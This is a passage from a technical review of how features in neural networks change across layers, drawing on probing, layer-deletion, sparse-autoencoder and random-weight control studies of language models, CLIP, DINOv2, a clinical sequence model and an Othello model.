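Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. The figures below are for linear probes.

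| ELMo layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is slightly better on accuracy, and layer 2 is clearly better on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read in layer 1, which would help a probe predict any property that depends mostly on the word. In other models, the same effect could make grammar seem to emerge in earlier layers than it does.

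*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" a single label everywhere, whereas the real word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the task is pure memorisation, so it resembles natural language rather poorly. Still, the ELMo results show that small differences in accuracy are a weak basis for ranking layers.

Memorised labels are less of a problem for dictionaries, because a sparse autoencoder trains without labels. The problem returns when researchers use a probe to choose latents, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for tense and gender. An early-layer dictionary with a latent for each common word could support an accurate part-of-speech probe without having any latent for nouns.

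Niu and colleagues' objections apply more directly to dictionaries. The average layer at which a latent fires is not very informative if the latent fires throughout the model, as many of Lawson and colleagues' latents did. The count of "semantic" latents at each layer can also change if the judge moves tense or grammatical number to another category.

### From masked words to next words

BERT's vector for a word can draw on the words that follow it. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes labelled "today" as a date at earlier layers and "china today" as the name of a television network at later ones. A next-word predictor cannot make this correction at "today", because its vector there cannot draw on later words. The two also differ in their last layers, which predict the word at the current position in BERT and the following word in a next-word predictor.

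Most of the dictionaries discussed so far were trained on next-word predictors, so the BERT results are at best indirect evidence about them. Probing also differs from dictionary learning. A researcher chooses a property before training a probe, and the probe can combine every dimension of the vector to find it. Dictionary training divides the vector into units without a property chosen in advance. A probe could therefore recover tense perfectly from a layer whose dictionary has no latent for tense, and a latent could represent a property nobody has thought to probe for.

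In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, including newer ones such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used residual-stream vectors to predict a word's base form and its inflection, which for "walked" are "walk" and the past tense.

Linear probes identified a word's base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy fell with depth. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, another model that reads in both directions, it fell from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy fell less for probes with a hidden layer, so later layers still contain much of this information but in a form that is harder to read linearly. Accuracy on inflection generally stayed between 90% and 100% at every depth.

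The base-form results support the claim that early layers are closest to individual words, but the inflection results suggest that grammar, at least tense and number, isn't confined to those layers. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the base-form probe has to choose among thousands of words and the inflection probe among a few categories. Identifying the base form could therefore become harder with depth even if both kinds of information degraded equally.

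In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied meaning through a wider set of properties, using 58 ratings and measurements of words, from frequency to concreteness and emotional tone. They compared five models that read in both directions with five next-word predictors, which had 24 to 64 layers. For each word, they took the vector from the word alone, from a fixed question about its meaning, or from an average over 50 natural sentences.

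With the averaged vectors, frequency tended to peak earlier than concreteness and emotional tone. Both kinds of model shared the order, although the correlation between two models was sometimes only a little above 0.3. This is better evidence than the BERT studies provide that some of the order carries over to next-word predictors.

However, the curves behind this order are broad and overlap. When the word appeared in context, scores stayed at 80% to 90% of the peak across much of the network. Isolated words gave later peaks and less even curves, which is a reason for caution about dictionary studies that feed the model one token at a time.

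In next-word predictors, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff cite similar recent work, including a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues, in which internal layers were often more useful than the last one for practical tasks. These results fit a shift in the late layers from representing the meaning of the current word to predicting the next one.

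In models that read in both directions, the size of the late drop depends on how the probes are scored. Tikhomirova and Wulff take the variance a probe explains with real labels and subtract the variance it explains with shuffled ones. The shuffled value is negative because a probe that fits noise does worse than guessing the mean. A layer with 0.5 on real labels and −0.2 on shuffled ones therefore scores 0.7, and a layer can score higher just because its probe does worse on shuffled labels. In the bidirectional models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by this score but 30% by plain explained variance. In next-word predictors, the share was below 1% by either measure.

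### Deleting and swapping layers

Probes don't show whether the model needs a particular layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tested this in two separate experiments, one deleting a single layer so that the residual stream skipped it, and the other swapping two neighbouring layers. They used four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, and a million tokens of text.

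Let f₄(x) be everything that layer 4 adds to a vector x, and f₅(x) what layer 5 adds. Then the output after both layers is

normal order: x + f₄(x) + f₅(x + f₄(x))

swapped: x + f₅(x) + f₄(x + f₅(x))

If neither layer's output depends much on what the other has added, both orders give roughly x + f₄(x) + f₅(x), and swapping layers 4 and 5 does little harm. The swap should do more damage if layer 5 relies on the result of layer 4.

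The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without further training. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less than deleting one. Changing the first layer did severe damage and left the model very uncertain about the next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Because the middle layers are robust, models are unlikely to process most text in a strict sequence of steps, each dependent on the one before. They could still work in broad stages, since a model might tolerate swapping layers 10 and 11 but not layers 5 and 20. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let many short paths through the model contribute to the same prediction.

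Lad and colleagues count extreme sensitivity to deletion as a sign of their first stage, detokenization, but that link looks weak. Busigin and Pinter found that GPT-2 XL takes until layer 7 to join two fragments of a word, but only the first layer is catastrophic to remove. Lad and colleagues describe this layer as an extension of the embedding. Deleting it gives every later layer an unfamiliar input, which would cause great damage even if no words needed joining. Deleting layers 2 to 7 could also do little damage on average because most words in ordinary text are a single token.

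### Four stages and two kinds of neuron

The other evidence for the stages comes from attention patterns, the logit lens and neurons. It covers eleven models, the earlier eight plus three of Microsoft's Phi models.

| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens | Attention to the previous five tokens is highest in early layers |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
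| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens moves faster towards the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and tokens that are no longer useful | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs are largest |

Prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few tokens, emerged around the midpoint of the eleven models, peaked about 85% of the way through, and then declined. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a few tokens, were densest in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same sequence in GPT-2 medium and Pythia, so the main additions are the Phi family and a wider range of sizes. Phi models had five to eight times as many of these neurons per layer as GPT-2, relative to layer size.

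The word "ensembling" reflects another experiment, in which Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single-neuron probe, and some were more accurate than the model itself. This supports the idea that many neurons contribute to one prediction, though the experiment tested only one suffix.

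The neuron counts support what the common summary says about late layers. But like the logit lens, they reflect only direct effects on the output scores, so the apparent transition at the midpoint may be partly due to the method. The layer-deletion results don't depend on the lens, but they show a difference only at the two ends of the model, with no boundary at the midpoint.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and say that the boundaries between them are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once. Their curves average over all tokens, so a transition that is abrupt for each token could look gradual if it happens at different layers for different tokens.

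### Individual neurons in 2026

Researchers have recently returned to studying single neurons, which could show how features change with depth without any dictionary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are treated separately. The share varies with depth and with how weak an activation can be and still count, but the 90% is a single figure for the whole model, so it doesn't show the direction of any trend across layers.

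The essay also reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata attributes the earlier result to architectural problems, made worse by weak interpretability tools. A fall in interpretability towards the output can therefore come from a particular model's design and needn't mean that deep features are inherently obscure.

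The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and written descriptions of the neurons could be used to distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. These figures also cover the whole model, so they can't show a trend with depth.

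*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares layers more directly, by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. Shone and Dunlap conclude that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, yet an automated description of when it activates does not include the name.

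The stable meaning of outputs across layers is evidence against the idea that each stage needs its own code. There could still be stages, with early and late neurons writing different kinds of information. If dictionary latents also keep a stable meaning, that is another reason to doubt that so many features really vanish between neighbouring layers.

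## Vision transformers, CLIP and models of other data

Nearly all the models discussed so far predict words, either the next one or a masked one. Their late layers may have output features because those layers are late or because the training task requires predicting a word. A model that never predicts words can help separate these explanations. If late output features come from next-word prediction, an image model should either lack them or have a counterpart suited to its own task. Image models should also show the progression from simple to abstract features if it comes from depth alone.

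### What image models learn to produce

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, much as a language model does with tokens. It also has a summary token, usually called CLS, which starts as the same vector for every image and collects information from the patches through attention. One common 12-layer version represents an image as 49 patches and one summary token.

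Researchers have trained dictionaries on image models with three kinds of training:

- Supervised vision transformers learn to name what is in an image.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. It compares the final vector of the summary token with a vector for the text.
- DINOv2, from Meta, learns without labels or captions, by matching another network's output for whole images and for hidden patches.

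CLIP's output depends only on the summary token, so the contents of its patch vectors after the last layer don't affect it. DINOv2's training also depends on the patch vectors. A late patch latent could therefore matter in DINOv2 but be useless in CLIP.

### From colours to scenes

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared residual-stream dictionaries at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. At each layer, they looked at the three latents most active on one patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The latents were hard to interpret at layer 2, responded to the bridge's triangular shape at layers 5 and 8, and represented the bridge itself at layer 11.

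This is the expected order, but it rests on a single patch. Lim and colleagues also had a measure that could test it on whole dictionaries. For each latent, they took the images that activate it most and calculated the share *p* of the total activation that comes from each class of object:

label entropy = −Σ p log p

A latent that fires only on rabbits scores 0, and one that fires on blue things of every kind scores high. A latent for dogs in general also scores high because the dataset treats breeds as separate classes. The study therefore adds a second measure of how far apart the classes are. Averages of both measures at each layer would show whether latents become more specific to kinds of object with depth, but the study does not report them.

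*VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a similar progression at six depths of a larger CLIP model with 24 layers. Early latents capture colours and simple textures, middle latents capture objects, and late latents capture scenes. The evidence is again a set of examples. The researchers chose layer 18 for their case studies because its latents match objects well. That layer is almost four fifths of the way through the model, so the boundary between objects and scenes is evidently loose.

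*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and selects dictionaries with an FVU below 0.15 at each layer. This design is well suited to separating the effects of depth from those of training, because the three models share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. The researchers also point out that most earlier studies focused on the later layers and relied heavily on visual examples.

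The last layer of DINOv2 fits the progression less neatly, because it still has features for shadows and textures, which sound like early features. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on the model's output and measured which latents mattered most to simple classifiers for three tasks. The top 50 latents for outlining objects all fired along boundaries. The important latents for estimating distance responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

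DINOv2's training probably explains this, because it requires the model to represent individual patches as well as the whole image. The latents may also be more complex than they sound, since finding the outline of an animal's ear requires more than detecting an edge.

Fel and colleagues did not train dictionaries for earlier layers, but they used linear probes to test how well each layer represents a patch's position. The probes recovered the exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12, and then their accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, position occupied only about two dimensions. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that a word's base form becomes harder to read with depth in language models. These measured declines suggest that a model can lose exact details of its input without being trained to predict the next word.

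Less exact spatial information persists into later layers. In *Sophon* (2026), linear probes for direction, such as left or right, did best at layers 11 to 20 of the 24-layer models DINOv2-large and SigLIP-large. SigLIP learns from captions and DINOv2 doesn't, but probes on both reached about 85%, as did probes on CLIP, so the training task seems to matter little for this property.

### Image patches and the summary token

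*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of a 12-layer CLIP model, some trained on all tokens and others on only the summary token or only the patches. The first two columns of figures below come from ReLU dictionaries trained on all tokens with the same sparsity penalty. Layer 2 is missing because its penalty was different. The last two columns come from TopK dictionaries trained on the summary token, with 64 active latents.

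| Layer (0 to 11) | Average L0, all tokens | L0 on the summary token | Variance explained, summary token only | Live latents, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 90% | 46.8% |
| 1 | 1,508 | 27 | 96% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 | 94% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 92% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 87% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 86% | 94.6% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 84% | 98.0% |

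The average for all tokens, which is dominated by patches, rises until layer 4 and then mostly falls. The dictionaries explain about 98% of the variance at each of these layers, so differences in fidelity can't account for the change. Deng and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in BERT.

But these L0 values are too high to count features. CLIP's vectors have 768 entries, so a dictionary with 2,000 active latents uses more numbers than the vector itself. A companion paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), gives results for all tokens with only 64 active latents. Explained variance was 68% to 70% at layers 2, 3 and 5, and 78% to 83% from layer 6 onwards. This roughly supports the view that the early middle of the model is hardest to describe sparsely, although layer 4 reached 80%.

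The summary token, in contrast, needs more latents at deeper layers, and with 64 latents its explained variance is lowest at the last layer. The trend starts this way because the token is initially identical in every image and has little to represent until attention brings in information. A nearly constant vector can also leave latents dead through the offset that Simon and colleagues described, so having only 5% of latents live at layer 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the token has so few features.

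CLIP's summary token shows no sign of the narrowing that Deng and colleagues saw in BERT's late layers. A caption can mention any part of an image, so a detailed final description may suit CLIP's task better than a short list of candidates.

The gradual build-up seems to be absent in DINO. Joseph and colleagues report an L0 of 347 on DINO's summary token at layer 0, 959 at layer 1 and 1,084 at layer 11. However, they don't list the sparsity penalties for DINO, so differences between its dictionaries may hide a trend.

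They also suggest that patches use fewer latents late in CLIP because information moves to the summary token. This would fit CLIP's training, but the evidence is weak. In the patch-only dictionaries, 100% of latents were live at layer 7 and 56% at layer 11, but only 45% were live at layer 1. The penalties ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, which could easily produce such differences.

DINOv2 may store most of its global information outside its summary token. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has four extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any image patch. Across 1.4 million images, only one latent fired exclusively on the summary token, while hundreds fired exclusively on the registers. Many of these register latents appeared to represent lighting, motion blur or lens effects, though those descriptions are based on selected images.

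Vision dictionaries generally have a higher L0 than those for language models. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), a single image activates roughly 29,000 (about 5%) of the 589,824 latents in the transcoders for all 12 CLIP layers. One reason may be that a patch contains more information than a text token, since one CLIP model divides a whole image into about 50 patches. The number of active latents also depends on the choice of dictionary, and these transcoders allow 1,024 per token.

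### Output features without output words

CLIP has no list of next tokens, but researchers can see whether a latent moves an image closer to a particular piece of text. In their steering paper, Joseph and colleagues compared each image with 5,000 concept names and converted the similarities into probabilities. They then amplified one latent and measured

steerability = Σ (change in each concept's probability)², averaged over images

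If steering moves all the probability to one concept that had almost none before, the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such concepts, the score is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, which was the cut-off for a steerable latent.

At the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents passed. About 100 of them were almost perfectly steerable, including one that made CLIP match any image with "dragon". These are a plausible counterpart to the late latents in language models that promote particular words. They affect the concepts that captions describe, as one would expect from CLIP's training.

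Typically, 10% to 15% of latents in the deeper layers were steerable. As in language models, though, a late latent has fewer layers between it and the output, so its effect is easier to see. This comparison therefore can't rule out a similar role for early latents.

Lim and colleagues found latents at layer 11, late in CLIP, that fire both on pictures of something, such as Christmas, and on the written word for it. At the same layer, keeping only the latents most active for each class preserved much of the model's ability to classify images, while removing those latents badly damaged it. Removing the same number of random latents had little effect. This is causal evidence that layer 11 has features suited to classification, but the study didn't repeat the test at other layers.

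Joseph and colleagues did compare layers when they suppressed latents for misleading information. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they suppressed latents for blond hair to improve gender classification. On Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water backgrounds, they suppressed latents for the background to improve bird classification. The table shows accuracy for the group of images on which CLIP did worst. The relaxed rule allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%.

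| Dataset | Without suppression | Best result, strict rule | Best result, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Suppressing random latents hardly changed these accuracies, so the improvements depend on which latents are suppressed. The best layer is much less certain. The CelebA scores differ by multiples of about 0.56 points, which suggests a group of 180 images. If so, suppression at layers 7 and 8 corrected six images, and suppression at layer 11 corrected five. The table also uses the best of several dictionaries at each layer, which makes small differences even less reliable.

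According to the paper's abstract, suppression works best in the middle layers, but layer 2 of 12 is an early layer. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate early, and local ones such as hair later. This seems to conflict with the finding that scenes appear late in CLIP, but the model could distinguish water from land by colour and texture before it represents a lake as a scene.

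Other steering results don't show which layer is best to steer. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) improved classification on three datasets by steering the summary token of a 24-layer CLIP model, but that experiment changed only the last layer. Joseph and colleagues also used only the last layer for their defence against images with misleading words written on them.

### Medical records

Some models predict the next token in data other than language. We can use them to test whether the progression depends on language, but not whether it depends on next-token prediction. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* examines FlatASCEND, an eight-layer model of patient records in which each token is an event, such as a drug or a high test result. The table compares TopK dictionaries with 3,072 latents for outpatient records.

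| Measure | Input | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on only one type of event | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of event types per latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Category entropy | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Unlike most of the results from vision, this progression comes from counts over whole dictionaries, which don't require anyone to choose examples or write labels. But the starting point makes the change look more impressive than it is. The input vectors haven't passed through any attention block, so the latents there can hardly respond to anything except the current event. There are also only 220 types of event, so the dictionary has more than enough latents to give each type its own. Comparing layers 1 and 6 would show more about what the model does.

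The average of 29.9 may also exaggerate how abstract the later latents are, because a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. One layer 6 latent in a dictionary for intensive-care records fires on 32 types of event, but high white blood cell counts dominate its activations. A latent with 85% of its activation from one category and 15% from another would have an entropy of about 0.43.

The counts cover only the input and layer 6, so they can't show whether latents become more specific again near the output. Reconstruction error gives only mixed evidence that they do. For outpatients, explained variance followed a U-shaped curve, falling from 100% at the input to 84.8% at layer 6, then rising to 86.0% at the end. The study describes the same curve for intensive-care patients, but its full results show their explained variance falling throughout, including from 89.5% at layer 6 to 88.4%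 at the end.

Deeper latents were also less reproducible. When the researchers retrained the outpatient dictionaries from different random starting values, 42.3% of latents had a close match at the input, 21.0% at layer 6 and 19.8% at the end. Individual examples from deep layers, such as a latent that combines signs of heart damage with a high white blood cell count, are therefore less reliable than the overall counts.

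### A model that plays Othello

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer model on random legal games of Othello. Each token is a move, and the model learns to predict the next one without seeing the board. Because players flip each other's discs, the model has to work out each tile's current colour from the list of moves.

For each layer, Du and colleagues trained dictionaries from ten random starting points and looked for latents that could be used to tell whether a tile was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. At layer 1, the best latents were mostly for tiles at the edges and corners. At layers 2 and 4, more were for tiles in the centre. They suggest that the model first represents the fixed shape of the board and then the tiles that change. They read this pattern from heatmaps, but it draws on all ten starting points rather than a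 single chosen example.

A simpler explanation is that the order reflects how much computation each tile needs, just as words with more fragments take more layers to assemble. A disc in a corner can never flip, so its colour depends only on who played there, but a disc in the centre may flip many times, so the model has to take later moves into account.

Du and colleagues also looked for latents that identify stable discs, which can't flip for the rest of the game. They counted a match whenever a latent identified stability on a tile with an AUROC above 0.8. Among the latents listed for one starting point, there were 8 matches at layer 1, 45 to 47 at each of layers 2 to 4, and 6 at each of the last two layers. For another starting point, there were 19 at layer 1, 32 to 44 at each of layers 2 to 4, and 14 to 17 at each of the last two.

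The measured number of latents representing stability rose and then fell with depth, but the fall may reflect the dictionaries more than the model. Linear probes for the state of the board became more accurate with depth, so the later layers still contained that information. The researchers also caution that these latents may actually detect arrangements of edges and corners.

The study didn't look for latents that represent legal next moves, which would be this model's version of late output features. A researcher could count them at every layer by checking which latents fire when a particular move is legal, then remove them to see whether the model becomes less likely to predict that move.

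## Whether the three-part division is real or produced by the method

Suppose a property of a model's latents rises by the same amount at each of 24 layers. If we split the layers into three groups of eight and replace each layer's value with its group's average, the averages account for 89% of the variance between layers. A division into early, middle and late can therefore fit quite well even if the property doesn't change abruptly at the boundaries.

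The method can also produce part of a pattern. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave the decoder a separate vector for every token, most single-token latents disappeared from the dictionary, although the model was the same.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The pattern could come from real stages, from a steady change that readers cut into three, or partly from the dictionaries and describers. All three could be partly true, but they predict different things:

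- Distinct stages: many properties should change at the same few layers and stay fairly constant in between. Layers within a stage should resemble each other more than equally distant layers on either side of a boundary.
- A gradient: the similarity of two layers should depend mainly on the distance between them. Different properties can change at different depths, and a smooth curve should fit at least as well as three groups.
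- An effect of the method: the pattern should change when researchers change the dictionary or the describer but not the model. Some of it should also appear in a network that has learned nothing.

### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the pattern needs a trained network. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained residual-stream dictionaries with 32 active latents for five versions of each:

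- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", before any training
- a model with random values in every weight matrix, including the embeddings, but with the original mean and variance of each matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise instead of token embeddings, so that a word has a different vector each time it occurs

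The noise version is a control and should fail, because nothing in its input is consistent. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary. The descriptions were then scored by fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In Pythia-6.9B, the description scores for the trained model and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks did relatively worse in the smallest model. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, scores generally fell with depth, and the trained and random versions looked similar. Such a fall therefore needn't reflect anything the model has learned.

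Token diversity separated the trained networks from the random ones much better. Heap and colleagues calculated each latent's token entropy, which is like the label entropy used for images but with tokens instead of object classes. A latent that fires on only one token scores 0. The entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

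The paper also gives the values for two randomly sampled latents per layer in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B. The table shows their averages, with the step 0 model as the untrained network.

| Layer | Token entropy, trained | Token entropy, untrained | Score, trained | Score, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
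| 12 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Two latents per layer are far too few to establish a curve, but they show how an untrained network can score well. One of the untrained network's latents at layer 28 fires on the token "old" in "44-year-old", "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". Its description, which mentions the token and age, scores 0.97. The trained model's latents at that depth are less tied to specific tokens and harder to describe.

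A simple calculation shows why a dictionary can find such latents after many random layers. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list with only a few non-zero entries and D contains a direction for each entry. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Although the directions are different, the sparse list z is the same, so a dictionary could still recover it. In a language model, the token at each position is a natural source of such a list. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network could make some data look sparser. They don't determine which effect matters more.

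### How researchers replied

Some replies disputed the result's implications for dictionaries, but not the result itself. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that Bricken and colleagues had trained a dictionary on a random one-layer model in 2023. The dictionary had many single-token latents, and they could not make much sense of the others. The commenter thought the single-token latents probably explained the similar scores, because they are the easiest kind to describe. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and expected latents from random networks to be much worse.

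Heap and colleagues largely agree. They leave open the possibility that dictionaries find more in trained models than in random ones, and they recommend measuring the abstractness of latents. They also cite work on chess, where dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to a rare token, so preserving the input's sparsity may do less to help a dictionary find it.

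The replies defend dictionaries well in general, but they don't make description scores a better way to compare layers. If mainly single-token latents get high scores, the layers with the most of them will score best.

### Why the early statement is affected most

An untrained network can have token latents at every depth, because consistent embeddings are enough to produce them. Their presence in the first layers of a trained model is therefore weak evidence about what those layers have learned to do. Better evidence for the claim about early layers is that latents become less tied to single tokens with depth in trained models but not in untrained ones.

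The claim about the middle layers is less likely to be a product of the method. In a model with fully random weights, the English and Chinese words for "salt" would activate the same latent only by chance. A randomized model that keeps its trained embeddings would be a stricter control, because those embeddings might already place some translations close together. Running the overlap test on both models would show how much of the sharing between languages requires trained layers.

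For the claim about late layers, a random output matrix should give most latents an arbitrary list of promoted tokens. But Gemma 2 ties its input and output embeddings, so an untrained version might reproduce the high share of coherent output lists in the first layers, though probably not the rise in that share towards the output.

### Random directions in a trained model

Descriptions of abstract latents in the middle layers have a different weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted what the dictionary could learn. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version, kept each direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above in another, and froze the encoder at random values in a third.

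The tests covered the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. With about 160 active latents, descriptions from one dictionary whose decoder could move slightly scored 0.88, and those from the ordinary dictionary scored 0.90. The restricted dictionaries had latents for words that express kindness and for expressions about future events and deadlines. With the fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so learning when each latent should fire still mattered.

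An abstract label in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found one of the model's own features. A latent that responds to the same meaning in English and French is better evidence about the model, because even a latent with a random direction should do this only if the model's vectors for the two languages have something in common. All three layers in the experiment are in the middle or later part of their models, so it can't show whether random directions work better at some depths than others.

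Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the frequent ones. The latents counted at each layer may therefore mainly represent common features. If abstract features are rarer than literal ones, the count will understate how many there are.

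### Dictionary width

Random starting values can also change which latents a dictionary contains. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many TopK dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They compared each latent's decoder direction with those in the other dictionaries and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. A latent is stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries have a match, and unstable if at most 5% do.

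The table shows the share of stable latents at three widths.

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| | 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| | 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| | 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| | 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% |
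| | 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| | 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |

In GPT-2, the difference between layers 4 and 10 shrinks from 14.5 percentage points to 4.6 as the dictionary grows. In Pythia-160M, layer 4 has the smallest share of stable latents at the narrowest width and the largest at the widest. The drop at layer 7 is so sudden that a training problem might be partly responsible. Even without that layer, the order of layers 4 and 10 reverses.

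Stability and abstractness seem to be related, though they are different properties. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0% of descriptions of stable ones. In the narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, 21.9% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. If unstable latents are as literal at layer 4 as at layer 7, many of the literal latents in early GPT-2 dictionaries would be different with another seed.

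Unstable latents still represent something in the activations, because those from different seeds cover similar groups of directions. A new seed might replace one literal latent with another, leaving the proportion of each kind about the same. Counts by kind are therefore probably more reliable than examples of individual latents.

Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one. The share of stable latents was far lower in the random network, although descriptions of its latents could still score highly.

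### Sparsity and training data

At layer 7 of GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this at only one layer, so the result doesn't show how sparsity affects a trend with depth.

As training data increased, the unstable share at layer 7 fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that dictionaries can function alike without having reproducible features.

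Training dictionaries on too little data can create a trend with depth. Heap and colleagues compared dictionaries for Pythia-1B trained on 1 million and 1 billion tokens. The dictionaries trained on less data had only slightly lower description scores than the others in the earliest layers, but their scores fell sharply with depth. Someone with only those dictionaries might conclude that deep features are inherently hard to describe. Token entropy showed a trend consistent with that in other dictionaries, which is another reason to prefer token entropy to description scores.

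Some general latents may also be missing because more specific ones replace them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, called absorption, in dictionaries for images. When a latent for tennis rackets fires, a latent for tennis should fire too, but it may fire more weakly or not at all. If absorption is stronger at some depths, those layers will seem to have fewer general concepts than they do.

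### A design that assumed more features in deeper layers

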